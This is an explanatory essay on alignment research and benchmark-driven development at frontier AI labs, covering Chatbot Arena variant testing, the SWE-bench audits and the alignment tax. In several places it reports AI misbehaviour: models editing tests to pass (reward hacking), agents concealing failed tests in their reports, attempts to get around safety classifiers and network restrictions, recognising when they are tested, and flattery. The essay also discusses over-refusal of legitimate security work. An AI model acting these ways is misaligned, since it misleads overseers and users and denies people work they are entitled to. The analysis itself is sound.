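# Alignment research and benchmark-driven development at frontier AI labs

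## What alignment research, benchmarks and demos are, and what they compete for

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of a company, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and several Chinese developers and the French company Mistral build similar models. Each lab must keep deciding how much effort to put into making its models more capable and how much into making them behave as intended. Alignment is the degree to which a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking.

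Alignment research is work on producing, measuring or understanding alignment. It includes interpretability (working out from a model's internals what it is computing), scalable oversight (supervising a model on work that its supervisors cannot easily check) and the study of models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave. Capability has a simpler measure, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets anyone compare two models.

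It is hard to tell whether a given lab cares more about capability or alignment, because the same training process produces both, on the same chips and often with the same engineers.

### One model's life

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is a convenient example. A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and safety findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long, and nearly all of it is Anthropic's account of its own work.

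In pretraining, the first stage, engineers gather data, remove duplicates and unwanted material, and have the model learn patterns from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but does not yet act as an assistant. Some alignment work already happens at this stage, since developers can filter out examples that contain dangerous knowledge.

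In post-training, developers shape a model's abilities and behavior. They train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal strengthens the outputs the developers want. The reward may reflect human preferences between answers or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A growing share of recent capability gains has come from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. In post-training Opus 5, Anthropic also aimed to instill the values in "Claude's constitution", its document on how the model should behave.

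A badly designed reward hurts on both counts. If a coding task rewards the model whenever the tests pass, the model may learn to cheat by editing the tests, which raises its score. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification. If the specification is a coding score and a date, they stop when the model reaches the score. They may continue longer if the specification also limits how often the model misreports its own work.

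Anthropic tests several versions of a model, including snapshots saved at different points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which shows what the model could do for a malicious user. In one test, the helpful-only Opus 5 ran a simulated campaign to suppress votes and scored 23.5 out of 32, while the fully trained version refused the task. Staff also use a model internally before launch. When Anthropic monitored that use, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of outputs.

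The card gives roughly forty pages each to capabilities and the alignment assessment. I would not read much into that balance, but the two halves differ in how much they can establish.

A good result on an alignment test is harder to interpret than a program passing its tests, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now recognise tests more often. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs of this awareness than its predecessor, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

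Before launch, engineers wrap the model in a product, with filters, tools and a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message). When a launch date is near, they tend to fix problems in the prompt, because changing it is quicker than retraining the model. Testers found that Opus 5 gave long, over-detailed replies to people at risk of self-harm, and sometimes suggested substitute methods that clinicians dispute. Anthropic rewrote the system prompt of its claude.ai app before release, and reports that the behaviour became meaningfully less common. Outside developers who build on the bare model do not get that prompt, so Anthropic encouraged them to add similar protections. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published a month earlier, also describes handling problems largely through the system prompt and leaving the fix in training to future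 releases.

### Four activities that go by the name of safety

Suppose a coding agent finishes most of a job, but runs into a broken test and doesn't mention it in its summary. Training the agent to report the test is alignment work on a current product. OpenAI found the GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A customer would notice such an omission, though perhaps not until a week later.

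Alignment research aimed at more capable future models is quite different. For example, one team might train a model to pursue a hidden goal, then see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it with their tools. This doesn't change the current product, so customers wouldn't notice whether a lab had done it. The work is useful only if a later model picks up a hidden goal by accident and is capable enough to keep it out of its visible answers.

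Safeguards stop people from misusing a model. A lab needs them even if the model follows instructions faithfully, because some users give harmful instructions. One task is deciding what a cyber filter should block. Anthropic lets Opus 5 help find weaknesses in source code, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often need. Developers usually combine several barriers across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that if one fails, others can still prevent misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth.

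Customers notice safeguards mostly when they block legitimate work. Anthropic ran 61 malicious and 61 legitimate cyber requests through its coding tool, ten times each. Claude Opus 5 refused 89% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.8% of the legitimate ones. The smaller Sonnet 5 refused more of the malicious requests, about 92%, but helped with only about 92% of the legitimate ones. A security engineer doing legitimate work would soon notice that difference.

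Weight security protects a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model without the filters that run on the lab's servers. Customers don't notice this security work unless it fails. One task is building an isolated computing cluster for the most sensitive models. Anthropic has built one, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

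Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws part of this distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says the risk of misuse depends on safeguards and how developers test them, while the risk of losing control depends on whether developers train a model carefully, can look inside it and are willing to hold it back.

News coverage tends to blur alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) covered OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Despite the headline, this was an alignment problem, because the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes a safeguards problem, in which Anthropic postponed launches because its protections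 against misuse were too weak. When Anthropic announced that more than 100 additional employees would move to "safety" projects, the total covered all four categories, so it does not show how many of them will do alignment research.

### Benchmarks, leaderboards and demos

Some benchmarks measure things other than capability, such as one in the Opus 5 card that measures social bias. In one example, the model reads a short passage about two book-club organisers, aged 78 and 22, and is asked which of them was forgetful. The passage doesn't say, so the correct answer is "unknown". A second version supplies the missing fact. Opus 5 answered 100% of the unclear questions correctly but only 81.6% of the clear ones, so the first score is misleading on its own. The model was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the true answer would have confirmed a stereotype.

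Engineers at a lab use benchmarks to compare snapshots of a model and catch changes that broke something. Buyers, investors and journalists use them to compare competing labs' models. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. Buyers use it to draw up a shortlist, and lab managers use it to see how far ahead or behind they are. Benchmark-driven development means choosing data, training methods and release versions by their effect on published scores.

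A product demo is a live or recorded display of a model doing a task its developer picked. It gives staff a deadline for getting all the parts to work together, and it shows the public what the product is for, which a benchmark score cannot do. However, viewers see the run that worked and don't learn how many failed.

Scores have a related weakness, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because many benchmarks are out of date or cover a narrow range of tasks, and because some models have trained on the test questions.

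### What it means to prioritise

A lab prioritises alignment when it gives alignment scarce resources that could have gone to capability work or an earlier launch. Four resources are scarce enough to matter.

Alignment research, benchmarks and demos compete most obviously for compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts a lab's compute as the capacity it uses for research and development and for inference, which means running finished models. Chips that are serving customers are unavailable for research and development, where capability runs and alignment experiments compete for the rest. A lab can't always reassign chips between these uses, because developers may lack control over those that cloud partners use to serve their models, according to Epoch AI.

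Skilled staff are also scarce. Before its larger reassignment, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. Those teams build and run the product, so the transfer left fewer people for that work.

Alignment research, benchmarks and demos also compete for calendar time before launch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that labs should slow capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. In November he delayed pretraining of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. He estimates that a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, the model may not contribute to research on making future models more capable, but it may work on alignment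 and security once the company has cleared it for internal use. These are Anthropic's own announcements, and much of this was still a plan in early December 2026.

The last thing they compete for is the authority to stop a release. OpenAI used it on GPT-6.1 Astra, which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as ready to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". In both cases the company decides and can change its mind. Many labs set out some of the conditions for stopping a release in a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required protections.

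A system card doesn't give anyone the authority to halt a launch. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and released the models. That may have been the right decision, but a lab can fund risk measurement generously without giving anyone the power to stop a launch because of the results.

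Published papers are a poor substitute for any of the four. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) sorted 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability made up about 18% of the companies' papers and 13% of the universities', but Strauss and colleagues conclude that business incentives increasingly shape what these companies research. The companies' safety work increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before deployment. The alignment category also includes ordinary post-training methods, so some of those papers may be closer to product development than to research on future models.

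A lab can publish many alignment papers without giving alignment priority, as an invented case shows. A lab publishes forty alignment papers a year and has promised customers a new model on the 14th. On the 3rd, it has two snapshots to choose from. Snapshot A scores 74% on the lab's main coding benchmark and snapshot B scores 71%, but the alignment team's audit finds that A conceals failed tests in 5% of long tasks and B in 1%. The head of the team asks for three weeks to retrain A. Retraining would require chips the lab has booked for its next pretraining run and two engineers who are preparing the demo, and it would delay the release past the 14th. She can object but has no authority to delay the release.

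The lab releases A on the 14th, reports the 5% figure in the system card and adds a line to the system prompt about reporting failures. In the autumn her team publishes a good paper on concealed failures. This is genuine research, but it has no effect on which model the lab releases or when. A lab that released B would have given alignment more weight, even if it published no research. An outsider would have trouble telling the two labs apart, because labs mostly report results for the snapshot they release, and the first lab would never publish B's scores.

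## How benchmark scores and demos come to steer development

The hypothetical lab at the end of the last section released snapshot A because it led by three points on a coding benchmark. Long before that, the lab's engineers had made several other decisions with the same benchmark in mind, none of which required cheating.

Benchmarks first influence the training data. If a benchmark consists of bugs in Python projects, a team that wants a higher score collects more Python code and more bug reports. This is reasonable, since customers also have bugs in their Python code. The team then builds tasks for reinforcement learning. It needs thousands of tasks that a computer can grade, and the easiest design to copy is the benchmark's own, in which the model gets a code base and a description of a bug, and hidden tests check the fix. The model will probably improve more at these tasks than at work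 that can't be graded automatically, such as deciding which of two bugs to fix first.

Training produces many snapshots of the model, and staff compare them on the benchmark. Whoever runs the final test also chooses the set-up, including how long the model may think, how many attempts it gets and which harness it runs in. The harness is the program that passes tasks to the model and controls what it can remember. The lab then chooses which results go into the launch announcement.

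A manager could defend each of these decisions, but they all push the score up. There is no pressure to reduce how often the model conceals failed tests unless that rate also counts in the release decision.

### Goodhart's law and four kinds of misleading score

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes it in two forms. Goodhart's own version is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

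Goodhart's own wording is more useful here than the popular form because it identifies the relationship that breaks, between the score and the ability it is meant to measure. Among models not tuned for a coding test, those with high scores tend to be good at programming. A model tuned for the test may have reached its score some other way, so the relationship may not hold. The popular form is also a little too strong. After labs have spent a year trying to raise a score, it is usually still enough to tell a good model from a bad one, though it becomes less reliable for comparing good models.

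People use "gaming" for several different problems that need different remedies. Take a test made of 500 bug reports.

Contamination means that the model's training data included the benchmark's questions or answers. This can happen by accident, because bug reports and their fixes are often public web pages. Writing new questions solves the problem.

Overfitting means developers have tuned the model so closely to the test that its score has risen more than its ability at other work. A different kind of programming task might reveal this, but new bug reports from the same kind of project would not, since the model is good at those.

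In selective reporting, a lab tests several versions or settings of a model and publishes only the flattering results. This can happen even when the model and the test are both fine. The lab can fix it by publishing every run or letting an outsider do the testing.

In reward hacking, the model, rather than the lab, finds the shortcut. To catch it, someone has to check what the model did as well as its score. Unlike the other three, reward hacking is itself an alignment problem.

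### The best of 27

Selective reporting can raise a score even when no version of a model is better than any other. Suppose a lab has 27 variants with the same true ability and publishes only the highest score. Each variant's measured score is its true ability plus some normally distributed luck, with the same standard deviation for every variant.

A single variant has about a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above its true ability. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.977^27, or roughly 46%. On average, the best of the 27 scores about 2.0 standard deviations too high. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the lab publishes a score 20 points too high. On a fresh test, the chosen variant will on average score no higher than the others.

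Most of the gain in score comes from the first few variants. On average, the best of two variants scores 0.56 standard deviations too high, the best of 10 scores 1.54 too high, and the best of 50 scores 2.25 too high.

### Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by the organisation LMArena. The programmer Willison (2025) describes how it works in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. Visitors send a prompt to two randomly selected anonymous models and pick the answer they prefer. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns these votes into a score, adjusting for the strength of each model's opponents. A model with a 20-point lead wins roughly 53% of the votes against the other model. That is a small edge, but Willison notes that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

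Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025. To find models that companies were testing privately, they also collected about 5,800 match-ups from early 2025, including anonymous models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more on the Arena's separate vision leaderboard. Companies did not have to publish the scores of these variants, so they could submit many and reveal only the best. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

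The researchers also tried the method themselves. Several disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of one model without telling LMArena they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

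Their simulation of the effect is less convincing. In the summary of findings, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, but in the main text, testing 20 adds only about 50. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the result. The objection is correct, because the gain from selection is a multiple of the standard deviation. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. LMArena also points out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap.

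Much of this disagreement is about how many votes a variant has received when the company chooses which one to release. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the standard deviation was about 10 points, and the best of 27 such variants would score about 20 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. Both estimates of the inflation are far below 100 points, and the inflation shrinks if the Arena keeps collecting votes on the same model after release.

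LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024, that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025. It also promised that if a company tests more than 10 models in parallel, LMArena will label the released model's score provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

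A company that tests 27 variants also learns what Arena voters like, and a model tuned to their taste will keep its advantage however many new votes come in, even if it is no better at anything else. LMArena is therefore wrong to argue in its reply that any sizeable gain must come from a substantial improvement in the model.

Singh and colleagues have some evidence that training on Arena data improves Arena performance. They trained versions of a model with increasing shares of Arena data. As the share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks showed limited benefits. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result does not establish the same gain with human voters. This objection is fair, although Singh and colleagues report that ArenaHard correlates closely with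 the Arena. They also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which gives those companies more opportunity to train on it.

### Llama 4

When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", in a statement that Willison reproduced. The downloadable model was a different version.

LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's match-ups. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena ranked the downloadable version below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it 32nd.

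In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. But Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta said it was experimenting with many versions.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times more bluntly that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He was leaving to start his own company and says he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen this first-hand. By his account in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*,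 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

Meta chose one model for its score and released another, which didn't have the emoticons. A lab that releases the version voters like best risks releasing a flattering model, because people also vote for flattery. In the same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.

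### The SWE-bench audits

Taste should matter much less on SWE-bench Verified, where hidden tests check whether a program works. OpenAI published this set of 500 problems in August 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each one. The problems come from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. Scores on the benchmark became a standard part of launch announcements.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task, for example, is to improve the handling of Python type hints, but its tests import a function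 named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

By this count, about 82 of the 500 problems (16%) were flawed, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so labs were competing for the last few points below that ceiling. A three-point lead like snapshot A's would mean very little on such a test.

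OpenAI also checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each task over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID alone. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on problems they have already seen, but did not report how many points this adds.

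OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 broken. The company estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

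Some of these flaws make scores too high. The engineers found that in 9.4% of all tasks, the main fault was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A model that hasn't memorised anything can therefore score above 70% on a benchmark where 30% of tasks are broken, and it is hard to say what a perfect programmer would score.

Reinforcement learning can make such flaws worse. If a lab builds training tasks the same way, from old bug reports and their accompanying tests, it will sometimes punish correct fixes and reward incomplete ones. Rewarding incomplete fixes teaches the model that it can stop before the job is done. OpenAI did not test for this in its audits, but a team trying to raise a coding score could end up in this way with a model that conceals failures.

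The audits also matter for safety decisions, because OpenAI says it uses such capability results when deciding whether a model is safe to deploy. It also says flawed results can misdirect its research priorities. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones the industry uses. Still, it published the problems with its own test and then with the one it had recommended.

### One model, two scores

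OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

In the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same simple interface and keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

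The second harness followed a complaint from OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the company's engineers were puzzled by the low score, 7.8%, of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and later dropped old moves as well, so the model had to keep working out the game again. Turning on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

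In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the choice of harness matters more than how long the model thinks. These are some of the results on the games that ARC Prize does not publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, about $26,100 | 98.6%, about $17,300 |
| High | 54.8%, about $40,700 | 99.9%, about $18,800 |
| None | 35.2%, about $49,800 | 96.7%, about $23,500 |

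Both headline scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. An OpenAI customer may care more about the second. But comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter spread widely next to Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits that it printed this comparison itself. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

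There was a similar dispute earlier over SWE-bench Verified. The computer scientist Reiter (2025) describes how a researcher, Alejandro Cuadron, ran OpenAI's o1 model on the benchmark and got much lower scores than OpenAI had published. Reiter thinks OpenAI's changes to the set-up could perhaps be justified, but made comparison with other models meaningless.

Labs have more reason to investigate a score that looks too low than one that looks too high. OpenAI's engineers looked for a fault in the harness because Sol had done badly, and they were right to. But if a lab mostly checks its disappointing results, its published scores will drift upwards even if each correction is sound. OpenAI has sometimes investigated surprisingly good results too. It began to suspect contamination in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

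### Demos

A demo gives viewers even less to check. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its new Gemini model seemed to chat with a person in real time about what a camera was showing, such as a drawing or a map. A note with the video said that Google had reduced delays and shortened the answers. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reported that Google then admitted the model had not been responding to voice or video. *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that staff had prompted the model with still images from the footage and typed text.

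Google defended the video. Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, quotes Hsiao calling it "completely real" apart from some shortening. Google had also explained its method in a blog post the day the video came out. But most viewers don't read the blog post, and the edits concealed how Google had made the part that looked new, a spoken conversation about live video. *Google unlists misleading Gemini video*, by Peters, reports that Google removed the video from its public listings in 2024 after BBB National Programs, an American advertising watchdog, questioned its accuracy. A staged demo can also steer later work, because customers come to expect the product in the video and engineers have to build it.

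OpenAI handled a demo better in July 2026. Its post about ARC-AGI-3 opens with a video of GPT-5.6 Sol playing one of the puzzle games in two harnesses side by side. The caption identifies both harnesses and says the video is sped up. In OpenAI's harness, Sol solves all six levels, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A viewer who saw only this game would still overestimate the model, whose average score across the public games was 38.3%. The post gives that figure, so readers can correct the impression, which they could not do from Google's video alone.

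### Which results labs publish

Labs also choose which benchmarks to report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, checked which benchmark results developers had published for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Almost all the developers reported capability benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

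The survey also covered nine benchmarks for what it calls responsible AI, which includes fairness, security and factual accuracy. Most entries for these benchmarks were empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists attempts to get around its refusals. The AI Index had reported a similar gap in 2024 and 2025.

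Stanford HAI warns against concluding that the labs neglect this work. They run internal tests, attack their own models to find weaknesses and test for alignment, but they rarely publish the results on shared benchmarks. Fairness is also hard to score with a single measure, because one that suits a hiring tool may not suit a hospital. Independent evaluators such as Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena also mostly test reasoning, coding, mathematics and work with images.

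The gap is even weaker evidence about alignment research. BBQ, one of the nine benchmarks, measures social bias, and most of the others concern misuse or factual accuracy. None of them would have detected that snapshot A concealed failed tests. Even a complete table would be inconclusive, because some safety benchmarks largely track general capability. The survey does show that a buyer can compare several labs' coding scores in one table, but not their models' conduct. A lab with a better-behaved model therefore has trouble proving it.

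Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed several benchmark results in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after first posting it. Some of Astra's scores went up, and some of those for Anthropic's models went down. The changes may have been honest corrections, but a company that reports its rivals' scores alongside its own can make itself look better by raising its own scores or by lowering theirs.

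### What benchmarks are good for

Labs still have reason to pay attention to benchmarks, because several of the misleading claims above came to light when someone ran one. Meta's score of 1417 stopped being good evidence of the model's quality once LMArena tested the version people could download. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines many benchmarks into one index, also ranks the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch AI was tracking at its release, which is respectable but well short of what Meta's launch suggested. Cuadron could question o1's score because he had the same 500 problems as OpenAI, whereas nobody could have checked the Gemini video that way.

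Benchmarks also help engineers find real faults. Sol's poor result on ARC-AGI-3 led OpenAI to work out how much worse an agent performs when it cannot remember its own reasoning, and the company now tells outside developers to use the better settings. SWE-bench Verified eventually stopped being useful, but OpenAI says it gave a strong signal of progress at first, and it is hard to see how researchers could have compared coding methods without something like it. A lab that relied only on its own impressions of its models would be misled at least as easily as one that relied on benchmarks.

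Buyers mainly use public scores to rule models out. A company choosing a coding assistant can't try forty of them, so it might take the four with the best public scores and test them on its own code. The Decoder similarly advises that the most useful benchmark is how well a model does the tasks the buyer cares about. Public scores remain useful for ruling models out even when they are gamed a good deal, because a model whose score is twenty points too high still has to work during the trial.

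A benchmark score is most trustworthy when someone other than the developer ran the test, on the version customers get, with questions the developer had not seen. Few of the score tables published at model launches meet all three conditions, and Stanford HAI reports that independent tests do not always confirm developers' published results. Outsiders can at least repeat a capability test, but they usually have no shared benchmark for checking a lab's claim that its model rarely hides failures from users.

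## Whether alignment work costs capability

In the invented case of the two snapshots, the better-behaved one scored three points lower on a coding benchmark. Researchers call such a loss the alignment tax, which is the performance, compute or time a developer gives up to align a model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021. Later measurements vary widely. In one experiment, safety training halved a model's score on hard questions, while in others the loss was small or people preferred the trained model.

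### Points, chips and weeks

The simplest way to measure the alignment tax is by benchmark score. If a model scores S₀ before alignment training and S₁ afterwards, the tax is S₀ − S₁ when that is positive and zero otherwise. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way of training reasoning models to be safe, uses this definition. But the comparison is only fair at equal compute. Alignment training also uses compute, and a lab that used that compute for more coding training instead would have had a higher S₀. A simple before-and-after test misses this, so it can understate the tax.

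A lab can also try to recover the lost points by training for longer, so the tax can be measured in compute. If the unaligned model needs compute C₀ to reach some score and the aligned model needs C₁, the tax is C₁/C₀ − 1. Suppose each doubling of compute adds three points. Recovering two points then takes 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, times as much compute. This is a tax of 59%, which is expensive on a large training run.

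Managers probably think most about delay. Epoch's Capabilities Index puts many benchmarks on one scale. If the best models gain about 15 points a year on it, an alignment method that lowers a model's score by two points sets a lab back by 2/15 of a year, or about seven weeks. Two points is the gap between Claude Sonnet 5, at 156, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, at 158. Amodei estimates that a few months often separate the leading American companies, so a seven-week delay could move a lab down the ranking. At 15 points a year, the three weeks that the head of alignment wanted for retraining snapshot A equal about 0.9 points.

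A lab that loses two points on every model stays seven weeks behind where it would have been, rather than falling another seven weeks behind with each release. It would fall further behind if the delay lost it customers and therefore money for chips.

### InstructGPT

The best-known case of a low alignment tax is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI started with GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, and trained it on examples of good answers written by people. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the second one scored highly.

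OpenAI's evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. By their judgement, alignment training more than made up for a hundredfold difference in size, so the alignment tax was negative. InstructGPT also gave more truthful and less toxic answers, but it did no better than GPT-3 on two benchmarks of social bias. The alignment training took less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

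After alignment training, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some public benchmarks: two tests of reading comprehension, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and a test of French-to-English translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing further training on the original pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which helped the model keep its old skills.

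The InstructGPT result may not apply to current labs. GPT-3 already had many abilities that users found hard to use, because it would continue an instruction instead of following it. Teaching it to follow instructions made those abilities easier to use, and labs can't get that gain twice. The evaluators were also rewarding something users can see, which helped. InstructGPT is therefore little evidence of how much capability a model would lose if a lab removed a fault that users don't see, such as concealing a failed test.

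### Safety training on reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have given much worse results. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary Qwen model on worked solutions to hard problems. They then trained it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals, comparing two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every refusal follows the same short piece of reasoning, while in SafeChain the model reasons at length before responding.

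They measured reasoning with competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). To measure safety, they gave the model 1,000 harmful prompts and had another model count the harmful answers.

| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
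| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. One likely cause is that all 1,000 examples trained the model to stop thinking early, and it then did so on mathematics too, though Huang and colleagues did not test this. SafeChain lowered the score by seven points and left almost a third of the answers harmful. The ten-point drop on AIME amounts to only three of its 30 problems, but the model did worse on all three benchmarks.

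The apparent size of the alignment tax depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Safety training took about ten minutes on eight chips with DirectRefusal and about fifteen with SafeChain, so someone who counted only that chip time would call the tax negligible.

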